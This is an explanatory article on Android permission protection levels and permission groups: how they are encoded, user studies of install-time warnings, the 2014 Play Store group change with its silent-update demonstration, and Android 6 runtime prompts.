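# Android permission protection levels and permission groups as a classification of risk

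## Android permissions, protection levels and permission groups

In Android, Google's operating system for phones, tablets and other consumer devices, a permission is a named right, such as READ_CONTACTS, that an app must hold before it can use a protected function or piece of data. Android sorts its hundreds of permissions in two ways, by protection level and by group. A permission's protection level determines how Android grants it and to whom. A permission group is a set of related permissions, such as those for SMS, that share one prompt. Both date from the first version of Android's programming interface in 2008, though Google has since changed how each works. In 2025 and 2026, people designing controls for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling outside tools) proposed similar schemes.

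### Why an app has to ask

Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, which on a shared Linux computer would identify a person with an account. Linux then isolates the apps from each other and from the system, as Google explained in Android Developers' *System Permissions*, an older edition of its guide for programmers. This isolated environment is the app's sandbox, where it can draw its own screens and keep its own files without asking for permission. The address book, camera and text messages are outside the sandbox.

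An app typically reaches something outside itself by sending a request to another process, which checks whether the caller's user ID holds the right permission. The receiving process does the checking because Android cannot trust any app to enforce its own permissions. This reasoning comes from AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of the Android project's notes for people who build the system (AICP makes a modified version of Android).

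Every app has a manifest, a file that lists every permission the app may use. Any app can list any permission, but listing one does not by itself grant it. An app also declares a target API level, which is Android's internal number for the version the app was built for (23 is Android 6). This level decides which version's rules apply to the app. Only apps that target a level above 22 ask for permissions while they run, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Permissions*, part of the compatibility rules for phone makers. Apps that target lower levels were not written to handle a refusal and would crash if they met one, so Android makes the protected call fail silently for them.

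In *The Android Platform Security Model*, Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) describe a rule of multi-party consent, under which an action goes ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer all agree. They also hold that an operating system must not push technically detailed security decisions onto people without the skill to make them. These principles conflict, because asking the user about everything would break the second, while never asking would leave the user's veto with little effect. Android resolves this conflict separately for each permission by assigning it a protection level.

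### The four levels

In Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, its current guide for app programmers, Google names four levels: normal, dangerous, signature and appop.

SET_WALLPAPER, which lets an app change the wallpaper, is a normal permission. Android grants normal permissions automatically at installation because Google judges them low in risk. Users can find them listed on the app's page in the store. Some normal permissions guard against nuisance more than harm. For example, RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED lets an app start itself whenever the phone starts. Holding it has no security implications, according to a comment in the Android Open Source Project's *AndroidManifest.xml*, the file that defines the system's own permissions. But it can slow the phone's startup and leave apps running without the user's knowledge, so an app has to declare it.

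READ_CONTACTS has the protection level "dangerous", which Android uses for permissions that need the user's approval. These permissions give an app access to private data, or control over the device that could harm the user. Since Android 6 in 2015, the system has asked the user to allow or deny them in a prompt at run time.

Android grants a signature permission only to apps signed with the same key as the software that defined it. Developers sign their apps cryptographically, so a matching key means a common maker. BIND_VPN_SERVICE is one example. A VPN app contains a service that handles the phone's network traffic, and other apps should not be able to connect to it. The VPN app therefore requires any software that connects to the service to hold BIND_VPN_SERVICE. Android defines that permission, and only software signed with the phone maker's platform key can hold it. The VPN app doesn't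 hold the permission itself, and users aren't told about it.

SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW lets an app draw over other apps, as Facebook's floating "chat heads" did. It is one of the special permissions, which Google marks appop. Users grant these on a settings page, under "Special app access", instead of in a prompt. The process is deliberately laborious. AICP describes it as a way to make sure users understand what the app is requesting, for permissions that very few apps should ever have.

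### What one answer covers

A permission's protection level determines how Android grants it, while its permission group determines how much a single "allow" covers. People often confuse the two, perhaps because both show up in the same dialog box in daily use.

An app that reads and writes contacts, reads the calendar and sends text messages needs the permissions READ_CONTACTS, WRITE_CONTACTS, READ_CALENDAR and SEND_SMS, all of which have the protection level dangerous. They fall into three groups, for contacts, calendar and SMS, so the user sees at most three prompts. If the user has granted READ_CONTACTS and the app later requests WRITE_CONTACTS, Android grants it without a prompt because the app already holds a permission from the same group. Grouping reduces the number of dialogs, since there are more run-time permissions than anyone would want to manage individually.

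"Coarse" and "fine" therefore apply twice. A system could have just two levels, ask and don't ask, and still show a separate prompt for every permission: coarse in its levels, fine in what an approval covers. Or it could grade risk on ten levels and then let one "allow" cover everything the app had listed. Moving WRITE_CONTACTS into a group of its own would add a prompt without touching any level. Relabelling READ_CALENDAR as normal would remove a prompt without redrawing any group. The level does come first, since a group saves dialogs only where the level calls for one. (ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION and ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION use the same two words in another sense, for how precisely an app may learn where the phone is.)

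Google also commits more firmly to a permission's protection level than to its group. The system's manifest lists the level of READ_CONTACTS but gives its group only as the placeholder UNDEFINED, because the actual grouping is defined in the permission controller, the component that displays the prompts. Google warns programmers that a permission can change groups without notice and tells them not to rely on the grouping.

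### How Android stores a level

A protection level is an integer that combines a base type with zero or more flags. Android Developers' *PermissionInfo*, Google's reference for the class that describes a permission, lists the values. The base type occupies the lowest four bits and is 0 for normal, 1 for dangerous, 2 for signature or 4 for internal, which is for the system's own use and was added in API level 31. Flags occupy the higher bits, with values such as 16 for privileged, 64 for appop and 1,024 for preinstalled.

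In a manifest a vertical bar joins the parts, so signature|privileged comes to 2 + 16 = 18. To take the number apart again, Android compares it with two fixed masks, using the operation `&`, which keeps only the binary digits that two numbers share:

- base type: 18 & 15 = 2, which is signature
- flags: 18 & 65520 = 16, which is privileged

The vertical bar in a protection level means "or", so an app can get the permission if it qualifies under any of the parts. For example, MOUNT_FORMAT_FILESYSTEMS, which allows an app to format removable storage, is signature|privileged. An app can get it if it is signed with the platform's key, or if it comes preinstalled in a particular system folder and the phone maker has put that app and that permission on an allowlist. The Android Open Source Project warns manufacturers that a phone running Android 9 or later will not start if privileged apps are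 missing from the allowlist. A longer string of flags therefore usually means more ways to get a permission, though it may look more restrictive.

The base numbers are just names for procedures, not a scale of danger. Signature is 2 and dangerous is 1, but BIND_VPN_SERVICE is not twice as risky as READ_CONTACTS, or comparable with it in any obvious way.

Since 2008, Android's protection levels have grown mostly through added flags. API level 1 had four base types, and there are four now, not counting signatureOrSystem, which Google has retired in favour of signature|privileged. The flags began as extras for signature permissions. The two early flags made sense only with that base type, according to a code comment in the archive of the e Foundation, which makes a phone system derived from Android. Another entry in the archive shows that when Google added flags for installers and verifiers,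 it widened the mask to hold eight flags instead of four. Today's mask has room for twelve, and the public reference lists ten. Nearly all of them concern which app is asking, such as whether it came with the phone, is the installer or helps set the phone up, and hardly any describe what the app could do with the permission.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether knownSigner, which is for apps whose signing certificate is on a list, is a base type. Android Developers' *permission element* page, which explains how to declare a permission, lists it as one, but the *PermissionInfo* reference does not.

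### Is appop a level or a flag?

There is a bigger discrepancy over appop. Google writes in its developer guide that the system assigns special permissions "the appop protection level", but in the code appop is a flag. Its constant is PROTECTION_FLAG_APPOP, and the reference describes it as an additional flag and does not list it among the base types. The system's manifest also uses appop as a flag, giving WRITE_SETTINGS, another special permission, the level signature|preinstalled|appop|pre23|role.

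SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW illustrates the difference. Its protection level used to be dangerous, stored as 1. The change that the e Foundation records made it signature|system|appop, where "system" is the old name for privileged. The stored value became 2 + 16 + 64 = 82, and because 82 & 15 is 2, the base type is signature. Google has since changed the other flags but kept signature and appop, as shown in the Android Open Source Project's *Update PermissionPolicyTest* (a revision to Google's own tests) and OmniROM's *Allow setup app to have SAW permission* (from another modified version of Android).

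An app can get the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission in two ways. An app signed with the platform's key qualifies under signature, without any user action. A chat app from the store cannot qualify that way, so it depends on the switch that the appop flag provides. The switch controls a setting for each app, which has three relevant values: "allowed" lets the app draw over others, "ignored" refuses, and "default" makes Android check whether the app holds the permission in another way. The initial setting was once "allowed". Lau's code change, described in the note *Rescoping SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW*, replaced it because otherwise an app that had never declared the permission could have used it.

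The guide's treatment of appop as a fourth protection level is harmless for everyday purposes, but the label does not guarantee that the user gets to decide. CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, Android O, and Disappointment* (2017), a developer's blog post, reports that Android 6.0 sent users to the settings page for SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, but that from version 6.0.1 apps that requested the permission received it automatically and without notice. The post calls this a very poor decision for security. AICP also warns that most appop permissions have their own exceptions.

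| Level | Who decides | When | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | Google, in advance and for all apps | At installation | No question; the store's page lists the permission | SET_WALLPAPER |
| dangerous | The user | While the app runs, if it targets API level 23 or higher | A prompt to allow or deny | READ_CONTACTS |
| signature | The holder of the signing key; for Android's own permissions, the phone maker | At installation | Nothing | BIND_VPN_SERVICE |
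| signature with the privileged flag | The phone maker, by signing the app or by preinstalling and allowlisting it | Before the phone is sold | Nothing | MOUNT_FORMAT_FILESYSTEMS |
| appop (a flag, usually on signature) | The user, for apps that qualify no other way | When the user opens the settings page | A switch under "Special app access" | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW |

### What the levels do not record

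Google writes in Android Developers that a permission's protection level "characterizes the potential risk" in the permission and indicates the procedure for granting it. In practice, the level conveys the procedure better than the risk. A programmer who knows that a permission is classed as "dangerous" can expect a prompt but learns very little about what could go wrong.

A permission's protection level does not indicate whether an action can be undone. An app with SEND_SMS can send a message that cannot be recalled. Reading the calendar with READ_CALENDAR changes nothing on the phone, but a copy that leaves the phone cannot be recalled either. An app with WRITE_CONTACTS can damage an address book that the user may not have backed up. All three permissions have the same stored value, 1, which means dangerous. The levels also do not separate reading from writing. READ_CONTACTS and WRITE_CONTACTS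 are both dangerous, and the normal level covers both reading and writing an app's synchronisation settings.

Android does record one consequence, cost to the user, in a field separate from the protection level. In that field, SEND_SMS is marked costsMoney. It is also marked "hard restricted", meaning that an app normally cannot hold the permission until the app's installer has put the permission on an allowlist. Google could presumably have added a marking for irreversible actions to the same field, but there is none.

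Android also assigns a level to each permission separately, though some risks come only from a combination. It grants INTERNET, which lets apps "open network sockets" according to Android Developers' *Manifest.permission*, at installation without asking the user, but it shows a prompt for READ_CONTACTS. An app with both permissions can copy the address book to a distant server, which is much harder for an app with READ_CONTACTS alone. READ_CONTACTS has the same level and prompt whether or not the app also has INTERNET.

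## Approval at installation and the first group approvals, 2008 to 2014

For Android's first seven years, users approved an app's permissions once, before installing it. They had to accept every permission in the app's manifest or do without the app. Permission groups were only headings in the on-screen list until June 2014, when Google's app store began to treat acceptance of one permission as acceptance of its whole group, including permissions the app had not yet requested.

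### The levels of 2008

The first version of Android's programming interface had four protection levels: normal, dangerous, signature and signatureOrSystem. Google defined them on a reference page, *&lt;permission&gt;*, archived in 2012. Normal was the default, so a permission counted as low-risk if its author set no level.

Google's definition of the dangerous level called for a safeguard without specifying which one. Because these permissions carried risk, the system might not grant them automatically. It might show them to the user for confirmation, or "some other approach may be taken" to stop users from allowing them automatically. Google could therefore replace the list at installation with run-time prompts in 2015 without creating a new level.

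SignatureOrSystem was a wider version of signature. An app could get such a permission if it carried the right signature or belonged to the system image, the software built into the phone. Google meant the level for phones whose built-in apps came from several companies. If each company signed with its own key, one company's apps could not get another's signature permissions, even though the phone maker had chosen to include them all. Google nevertheless asked developers to avoid signatureOrSystem, because signature was enough for most needs and worked wherever an app was installed on the phone. Any app in the system image could get any signatureOrSystem permission, because there was no allowlist like the one behind today's privileged flag.

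The signature levels worked whether or not users paid attention. *A Methodology for Empirical Analysis of Permission-Based Security Models* (Barrera, Kayacık and colleagues, 2010) describes an analysis of 1,100 apps, one of which listed BRICK in its manifest, a permission that in theory lets an app disable the phone completely. BRICK is a signature permission, so listing it gained the app nothing. The only check on a dangerous permission was the person installing the app.

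Google set the protection levels of Android's own permissions, which numbered about a hundred in 2009. Any app could also define permissions to guard its own functions, and its developer chose their levels. Shabtai, Fledel and colleagues (2009) reviewed Android's security and checked their review on an early Android phone, the T-Mobile G1. In *Google Android*, they wrote that the developer's choice rested on "will, intuition or common sense". They were describing developers in general and did not examine how Google chose its own levels.

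The review advised developers to carefully balance their use of the normal and dangerous labels. Labeling a risky operation as normal may lead people to grant it unwisely. But Shabtai and colleagues considered the opposite mistake "just as risky", because if everything is labeled dangerous, the label lacks contrast and users may ignore it.

This warning is about the labels as a set. Even if every permission marked dangerous deserves the label, the label could become useless because users see it so often. This could happen even if Google marked few permissions as dangerous, since a single one that most apps need would put a warning in front of most users.

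### One answer for the whole list

Google did not review or restrict apps before they appeared in its store, then called the Android Market, according to the 2012 study *Android Permissions* by Felt, Ha and colleagues. Google relied on permissions to alert users to apps that might compromise their privacy or security. By July 2011, the Market held more than 250,000 apps, and users had downloaded apps more than six billion times.

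A user installing an app first saw a page with a description, screenshots, reviews and a "Download" button. Pressing the button opened a final page that showed the permissions in three layers. A large heading gave the category, such as "Services that cost you money". Beneath it, a smaller label described the specific permission, such as "Directly call phone numbers". Tapping the label opened a dialog with details, which for some permissions explained how a malicious app could abuse them. Permissions that Google considered non-dangerous were hidden unless the user chose "See more". The user could then accept all the permissions or cancel.

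Shabtai and colleagues described this as a choice about whether to trust the developer. They expected the decision to depend most on how badly the user wanted the app. They also thought it very likely that a typical user would download unsafe software and click through the warnings.

Google asked for approval at installation to avoid prompting people too often. According to its documentation, as quoted by Felt and colleagues, people who saw too many prompts would learn to say "OK" to any dialog. Other research supported this concern, finding that people dismiss security dialogs that interrupt a task. Showing one list before installation meant interrupting people only once, however many permissions the app needed.

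Android therefore combined a long list of permissions with all-or-nothing approval. The 2011 comparison *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* counted 75 permissions open to ordinary Android apps (out of 137 in all), against 15 on Windows Phone 7 and one on Apple's iOS. The list gave users a good deal of information, but they could only act on it by rejecting the app.

### How many apps triggered a warning

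A warning helps people tell bad apps from good ones only if good apps seldom trigger it. Suppose ten apps in a thousand are malicious and all ten trigger the warning. If 900 of the thousand apps trigger it, the chance that an app with the warning is malicious is 10 in 900, or about 1.1%, compared with 1% for all apps. If only 50 apps trigger it, the chance is 10 in 50, or 20%.

*The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) estimated that users saw permission warnings for about 90% of apps, a figure repeated in the 2012 study. These warnings were mostly about dangerous permissions, because the installation page hid the others by default.

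The abstract of *Do Static Permission Systems Work?*, a CITRIS seminar at Berkeley, described two consequences of such numbers. If every app has dangerous permissions, users cannot distinguish malicious apps from benign ones. The average harm from a security flaw in an honest app also remains high, even if every user reads every warning, because an attacker who takes over the app can do whatever the app was allowed to do.

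To examine which permissions cause the warnings, Barrera and colleagues collected the 50 top free apps in each of the Market's 22 categories in December 2009, 1,100 apps in total. They extracted the permissions from each app's manifest and recorded the app as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every permission it requested.

To find patterns in these strings they used a self-organizing map, an algorithm that arranges similar items near each other on a flat grid. Their grid had 10 by 10 cells, and each cell began with random weights, one for each permission. For each app the algorithm found the cell whose weights were closest to the app's string, then moved that cell and its neighbours towards the app:

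`new weights = old weights + h × (app's string − old weights)`

The factor h is largest for the closest cell and smaller for cells further away, and it shrinks as training goes on. After many passes through the data, apps with similar permissions end up in the same part of the grid. The researchers could then draw a separate map for each permission, with light areas where apps requested it and dark areas where they did not.

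The map for INTERNET was light almost everywhere, because 686 of the apps (62.36%) requested it. RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED, the tenth most requested permission, appeared in only 63 apps, and many permissions appeared in only one or two. The sample contained 119 distinct permissions, 38 of which developers had defined themselves.

Barrera and colleagues concluded that INTERNET was too broad and many other permissions too narrow. An app that only fetched advertisements had to request the right to exchange any data with any server. They suggested a hierarchy in which such an app could ask for INTERNET.ADVERTISING, limited to one advertising company's addresses. They also proposed merging rarely used permissions and natural pairs, such as those for installing and uninstalling shortcuts. The total number of permissions could then stay about the same, with finer distinctions where apps would use them.

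All the apps in this sample were free, and many free apps show advertisements, so the figure for INTERNET is probably higher than it would be among paid apps. The sample contained no known malware and left out less popular apps. It recorded only which permissions developers requested, so it does not show what users understood about them.

Some of the requests were mistakes. One app asked for ACCESS_COURSE_LOCATION, a misspelling of the permission for approximate location, and others listed the same permission twice. The researchers believed that Google had separated approximate from precise location so that a weather or news app would request only the approximate one. Dividing a permission this way protects people only if developers request just the narrower part, but many apps requested both.

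The same paper contained a simpler idea relevant to Shabtai's warning. Permissions that pose no serious threat on their own could be listed together, for information only, before the user decides about the riskier ones. Users might give each decision more attention if they had fewer to make, though the paper included no user test of this.

### Whether users read and understood the list

Felt and colleagues tested the warnings in two studies meant to check each other's results. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps in the United States and Canada. In October they watched and interviewed 25 users from the San Francisco area. These participants thought the research was about how people choose apps. They met the researchers in a coffee shop and used their own phones to find and install a shopping coupon app.

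The studies followed a model in which people must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it, in that order, before it can change what they do.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Even among the 42 people most concerned about privacy, only 40.5% said they had. In the observations, four of 24 participants (17%) looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the page contained them, and ten did not know they were there. With so few participants, the range of uncertainty is wide, from 5% to 37%, but the agreement between self-reports and direct observation makes the figure more credible. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (Rajivan et al., 2020) reports a later experiment in which 13% of participants clicked to view the permissions.

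Repetition seemed to have reduced people's attention to permissions. Of the ten participants who knew about permissions but did not look at them, three volunteered that they used to look. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did. Shabtai and colleagues had predicted this effect, but the evidence here is only a handful of remarks, and the study did not compare people who had seen many warnings with people who had seen few.

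When someone on a web standards mailing list complained that everybody clicked through Android's permissions, Felt (2012) replied that about 18% of people looked at them during a given installation and about 60% looked occasionally.

Users had more trouble understanding permission warnings than paying attention to them. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from a set of eleven, about what a warning would allow an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (2.6%) got them all right. The average score was 21%. People who reported looking at permissions did better than the rest but still averaged only 30.3%.

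An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no incorrect one. Under a looser standard, 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. Respondents often knew roughly what a permission concerned but misjudged how much it allowed. For READ_CALENDAR, 45.5% gave a fully correct answer, which required recognizing that the permission does not let an app add events to the calendar.

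Many of the errors seemed to come from the category headings. CALL_PHONE appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it could charge purchases to their credit card (27) as correctly said it could place phone calls (30). In the interviews, one participant saw READ_CONTACTS under a heading about personal information and concluded that the app could see his passwords. Participants' descriptions were too broad 29% of the time, and the researchers could trace all but three of these answers to a heading.

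People also struggled to work out what an app could not do. The researchers asked each participant whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine of the 25 answered correctly. Of the 21 people whose app lacked SEND_SMS, eleven thought it could send messages anyway, often because they assumed that Internet access or a permission about phone calls included texting. One of the eleven had some experience as an Android developer. To rule out texting, a user has to know that it requires a separate permission and that the app does not have it, which few people could know when there were more than a hundred permissions.

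In the survey, 56.7% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in the interviews, only five of the 25 participants could describe such a case. Two of these five could explain few or none of their own app's permissions, so people sometimes acted on a warning they had not understood. Only two participants paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had previously acted on them.

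Users who understand permissions might still protect others by complaining in reviews when an app requests too many. Five participants were aware of permissions and explained at least 70% of them correctly. Six participants said they had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, so information did spread this way, but the study did not measure how well this protected users.

### Fewer warnings, or finer ones

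Felt and colleagues recommended that Google show fewer warnings by classifying more permissions as non-dangerous and hiding them. They argued that an app that can connect to a Bluetooth device, for example, is unlikely to harm anyone. They wanted the remaining list to be short enough for people to remember, and the warnings to describe possible harms instead of technical resources. They also wanted better category headings, but they favored keeping the categories because grouping reduced the number of warnings.

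They advised against letting people accept or refuse permissions one at a time, which other researchers had proposed, and wanted to improve users' understanding first. Users who did not understand the permissions could not make good decisions about each one, so the extra choices would complicate the screen without giving them more control. The authors had tested only warnings at installation, when, as they noted, people cannot see which function of the app needs the permission.

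Barrera's proposal to divide INTERNET is compatible with this advice because the two studies focused on different people. A narrower permission limits what an app can do even if no user reads about it. It helps a careful developer request only what the app needs, and it limits the damage if an attacker takes over the app. Android could have divided INTERNET internally and still shown users one line about network access, or none.

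### Thirteen groups in the Play Store

By 2014 Android had around 150 permissions. That June, Google changed how its store, by then called Google Play, presented them. *Usability versus Privacy instead of Usable Privacy*, by Gerber, Volkamer and Renaud, compared the old and new screens using a German weather app.

The old screen listed each dangerous permission the app requested, and a "see all" button revealed the normal ones. The new screen showed only the names of groups, such as "Location" or "Photos/Media/Files". Tapping an arrow opened a description of the group, but did not list the permissions the app was requesting from it. The installation screen could show twelve of the thirteen groups. The thirteenth, "Other", appeared only on a separate page, reached through a "permission details" link at the bottom of the app's description. Full Internet access also moved off the main screen,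 on the grounds that most apps used it.

Google also changed when updates needed approval. Previously, users had to approve any update that added a permission. After the change, once a user had accepted any permission in a group, an update could add others from that group without approval. Users had to approve an update only if it requested a permission from a group new to the app or a new permission from "Other".

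Google could have made either of these changes without the other. For example, the store could have shown thirteen simple headings at installation and still asked about every permission that an update added. The new installation screen gave users less information but left them the same choice, to take the whole app or leave it, whereas the change to updates removed a choice they had previously had.

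Examples from Help Net Security's *Automatic updating of Android apps becomes riskier*, from SecurityWeek's *Android’s New App Permissions Setup Raises Red Flags* and from Gerber and colleagues show how the rule for updates worked:

| The app could already | The update adds the ability to | Did the store ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| learn the approximate location | learn the precise location | No |
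| read the call log | place phone calls | No |
| read the SD card | write to it | No |
| read text messages | send them | No |
| read web bookmarks | change them | Yes, because this was in "Other" |
| see Wi-Fi connections | connect to and disconnect from Wi-Fi | Yes, because this was in "Other" |

The groups joined permissions by subject, not by how much harm they could do. The SMS group, for example, included both reading and sending text messages, although only sending them can cost money. Yet Google separated reading bookmarks from changing them, and seeing Wi-Fi connections from controlling them. Gerber and colleagues criticised this as inexplicable, since a user who saw one of the two permissions on the screen would expect the other to be there too. Intended or not, the separation had the advantage that an update could not add the stronger permission without a new request.

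Even that request was hard to interpret. The approval screen did not display "Other", so a user might have to approve an update without seeing which new permission had triggered the request. The permission's name, with a green "new" beside it, appeared only on the details page. If the update also requested access to a new group, the approval screen listed that group but did not distinguish it from those the user had already accepted.

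### The test app

A software developer who used the name Tubeman built an app called Permission Tester to try out the new rule, Help Net Security reported. Gerber and colleagues also describe an example app by a Reddit user, apparently the same one, which requested many more permissions after an update. The call log shows how an app could do this:

1. The developer publishes a version that asks only to read the call log. The user sees the name of the group, accepts and installs the app.
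2. The developer publishes an update whose manifest also lists the permission to place calls.
3. The store compares the update with what the user has accepted. The new permission belongs to a group that is already on the list, so the store does not ask for approval.
4. If automatic updates are on, the phone installs the new version. The app can now place calls, and the user has received no notice of the change.

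Tubeman pointed out that most groups contained at least one innocent or common permission alongside some "more nasty ones". A developer could therefore request the most harmless permission in a group first and add the rest later. An app that started with one permission from each of the twelve visible groups could eventually hold every permission in all twelve without asking the user again.

The test confirmed that the store would behave this way, but it did not show how many developers took advantage of it or whether those who did had bad intentions. An app might start placing calls, for example, because its developer had added a useful button. Updates that asked for more permissions were common. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) found that about 25,000 apps requested additional permissions every three months.

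### The arguments over the change

Google said that the groups would simplify installation and help people make informed decisions about apps. On the risk of abuse, it said that it removed apps that broke the store's rules and had systems to protect users from harmful apps. The store therefore no longer relied on users alone, as it had in the early years of the Android Market.

Jon Oberheide, chief technology officer of the security company Duo Security, gave Threatpost a fuller defence. He said coarse permissions are easier to understand but can hide details that matter for security, while fine-grained ones offer stronger protection but may confuse the average user. He questioned the value of the notice about changed permissions if 99.99% of users ignored it, and said that getting updates onto phones quickly might matter more because they could fix security flaws. He also noted that malicious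 apps could exploit the most critical flaws in Android without holding any permissions.

The research of 2012 supports part of this case. Felt and colleagues asked for a shorter list and defended categories as a way to reduce warnings. But they also found that broad headings misled people and that the smaller labels held the specific information. Google kept the headings on the main screen and removed the labels. It also did not follow the advice to describe harms, since "Location" names a resource, as the older warnings had.

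The measured share of people who looked at permissions during an installation was about 17%, and Oberheide's 99.99% was a figure of speech. Neither 2012 study measured attention to permissions during updates, where the share could have been lower. Even a small group of readers might matter if they warned others through reviews. The new screen made it harder for these readers to see the full list, because they now had to find the "permission details" link.

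Georgia Weidman, who ran the security firm Bulb Security, told SecurityWeek that the change was a step in the wrong direction. She agreed that most users did not care much about permissions, but objected that they would get no notice when an update added permissions from a group they had already accepted. Marc Rogers, a researcher at the security company Lookout, said people needed to understand that they were in effect allowing every permission in a category.

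Gerber and colleagues compared this to signing a blank cheque, since users were agreeing to permissions that neither they nor perhaps the developer had yet thought of. They also saw problems with the new screen even for apps that never changed. A person who assumes that fewer permissions are better might prefer an app with four permissions in one group to an app with one permission in each of two groups. A barcode scanner that needed only the camera now appeared to request "camera(s), microphone(s)". The old wording "Your Location" had become "Location", which they thought would make people less likely to connect it with their own privacy.

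These last points are predictions, because Gerber and colleagues analysed the screens without testing them on users. They could not say how many people would choose the wrong app or misread the barcode scanner's request. The earlier interviews make the predictions plausible, because participants had drawn wrong conclusions from headings even when the specific labels were right below them. The objection to silent additions does not depend on how users read the screen, because even someone who understood every group perfectly would not have been told when an app gained a new permission.

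The critics advised users to turn off automatic updates for any app they did not fully trust and to check its permissions before each update. This let users refuse new permissions again, but it took repeated work and delayed security fixes, and faster fixes had been Oberheide's main argument for the change. Google could not easily have avoided this trade-off by changing the store alone, because Android granted an app's permissions only as a complete set. The store could not install a security fix while withholding a new permission that came with it.

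## Android 6 in 2015: prompts at run time and nine permission groups

Android 6, which Google released in October 2015, ended the rule that an app received either all its permissions or none. People could install an app built for the new version without first accepting a list of permissions. The app requested dangerous permissions while it ran, and users could allow one group, refuse another and change either answer later. They could also now install an update with a security fix without granting a new permission that came with it.

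### From the list to the prompt

Google had briefly offered a settings screen, App Ops, for switching off an app's individual permissions, but removed access to it in December 2013. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Google to restore it as a proper part of Android's settings and add a way to disable an app's network access. According to Android Authority, Google's Hiroshi Lockheimer later said that App Ops had come out "somewhat out of context", before apps had begun asking for permissions at run time. In a major release, Google could also change the programming interface so that developers could write apps that handled refusals.

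Mayrhofer and colleagues describe the change as a direct result of realizing that users were not equipped to decide on permissions at installation. A prompt at run time gives users more context, because they can see what they were doing when it appeared. According to the Android Developers Blog (2016), it also let programmers explain a request "without scaring users with a long list". Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, wrote that people could also start using an app sooner and that new permissions would no longer delay its updates.

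The new rules applied only if the phone ran Android 6 and the app targeted API level 23 or higher. Older phones still listed an app's permissions at installation, even if the app was new. Android 6 phones did the same for apps with a lower target level, so developers could put off the change by keeping that level. Users could still switch off these apps' permissions afterwards. An app that lost its calendar permission, for example, might find an empty calendar.

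Before Android 6, phone makers and mobile carriers could preinstall apps with dangerous permissions already granted, without notifying the user. From Android 6, they had to go through an exception process to do this, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*.

### One request, from the app's call to the stored answer

Suppose a messaging app needs to send a text message. It lists SEND_SMS and RECEIVE_SMS in its manifest, but installation grants neither. In its notes on the preview release, the Android Open Source Project explained what happens next:

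1. The user presses "Send". The app calls `checkSelfPermission()` to find out whether it holds SEND_SMS. It has to check every time, because the user may have revoked the permission since the last message.
2. If it does not hold the permission, the app can call `shouldShowRequestPermissionRationale()`. The result is "true" if the user has refused before without choosing "Don't ask again", which suggests that an explanation might help.
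3. The app calls `requestPermissions()` with the names of the permissions it wants and a number that identifies the request. The call returns at once, so the app keeps running while the user decides.
4. Android displays a dialog asking whether the app may have access to SMS. The system controls this dialog, and the question is about the group, not SEND_SMS alone.
5. The user answers. Android stores a grant in a central record and passes the result to the app's `onRequestPermissionsResult()` method, with the same identifying number.
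6. The app tries to send the message. The system service responsible looks up the app's user ID in the stored record and lets the call through.

If the user has already granted an app another permission in the SMS group, the app can later get RECEIVE_SMS without a dialog. The app's callback method receives the same result as if the user had just pressed "allow".

Android can also store a refusal. The second time the dialog appears, and every time after that, it includes a "Don't ask again" option. If the user chooses it, Android rejects later requests immediately and reports each one as a new refusal, so the preview notes warned developers not to assume that the user had just answered.

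An approval covered the whole permission group and lasted until the user revoked it in the settings. A user who approved an app's first text message therefore also approved all later ones until then.

### The nine groups

Google's documentation listed 24 dangerous permissions in nine groups. The table follows the copy of this list in *Android 6 and new privacy related settings*, a blog post about the release. A second copy, in *android developer tiny share-20160721* (2016), lists the same permissions for Contacts and Phone, the two groups that had changed or varied most.

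| Group | Permissions | What the group covered |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | READ_CALENDAR, WRITE_CALENDAR | Reading and changing events |
| Camera | CAMERA | Taking photos and videos |
| Contacts | READ_CONTACTS, WRITE_CONTACTS, GET_ACCOUNTS | Reading and changing the address book; listing accounts on the phone |
| Location | ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION | Learning the precise or approximate location |
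| Microphone | RECORD_AUDIO | Recording sound |
| Phone | READ_PHONE_STATE, CALL_PHONE, USE_SIP, PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS, READ_CALL_LOG, WRITE_CALL_LOG, ADD_VOICEMAIL | Reading the phone's status and identifiers; placing and handling calls; reading and changing the call log; adding voicemail |
| Sensors | BODY_SENSORS | Reading heart rate and similar data |
| SMS | SEND_SMS, RECEIVE_SMS, READ_SMS, RECEIVE_WAP_PUSH, RECEIVE_MMS | Sending, receiving and reading messages |
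| Storage | READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | Reading and changing shared files |

An app could list all 24 permissions, and the user would still see at most nine different prompts. The Camera, Microphone and Sensors groups had one permission each, so grouping made no difference for them. Phone and SMS together had twelve, half the total.

Google was still changing the groups a few months before the release. Tom's Hardware's *Android M Brings Fine Permission Control For Apps* listed eight groups at the announcement, and Storage was not among them. The preview notes included Storage, but they also placed the permission for the fingerprint reader under Sensors and two permissions for the owner's profile under Contacts. The final table includes none of these three permissions.

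### What the groups joined

Some groups combined permissions that most people would have little reason to separate. An app with access to a phone's precise location also has its approximate location. RECEIVE_SMS and RECEIVE_MMS both cover incoming messages, in different formats. If these had separate prompts, users would have to understand the formats but would gain little extra control.

The SMS group still combined reading messages, which can expose private conversations, with sending them, which can cost money. A user who wanted an app to read a confirmation code from an incoming message could not allow that and refuse the group's other permissions.

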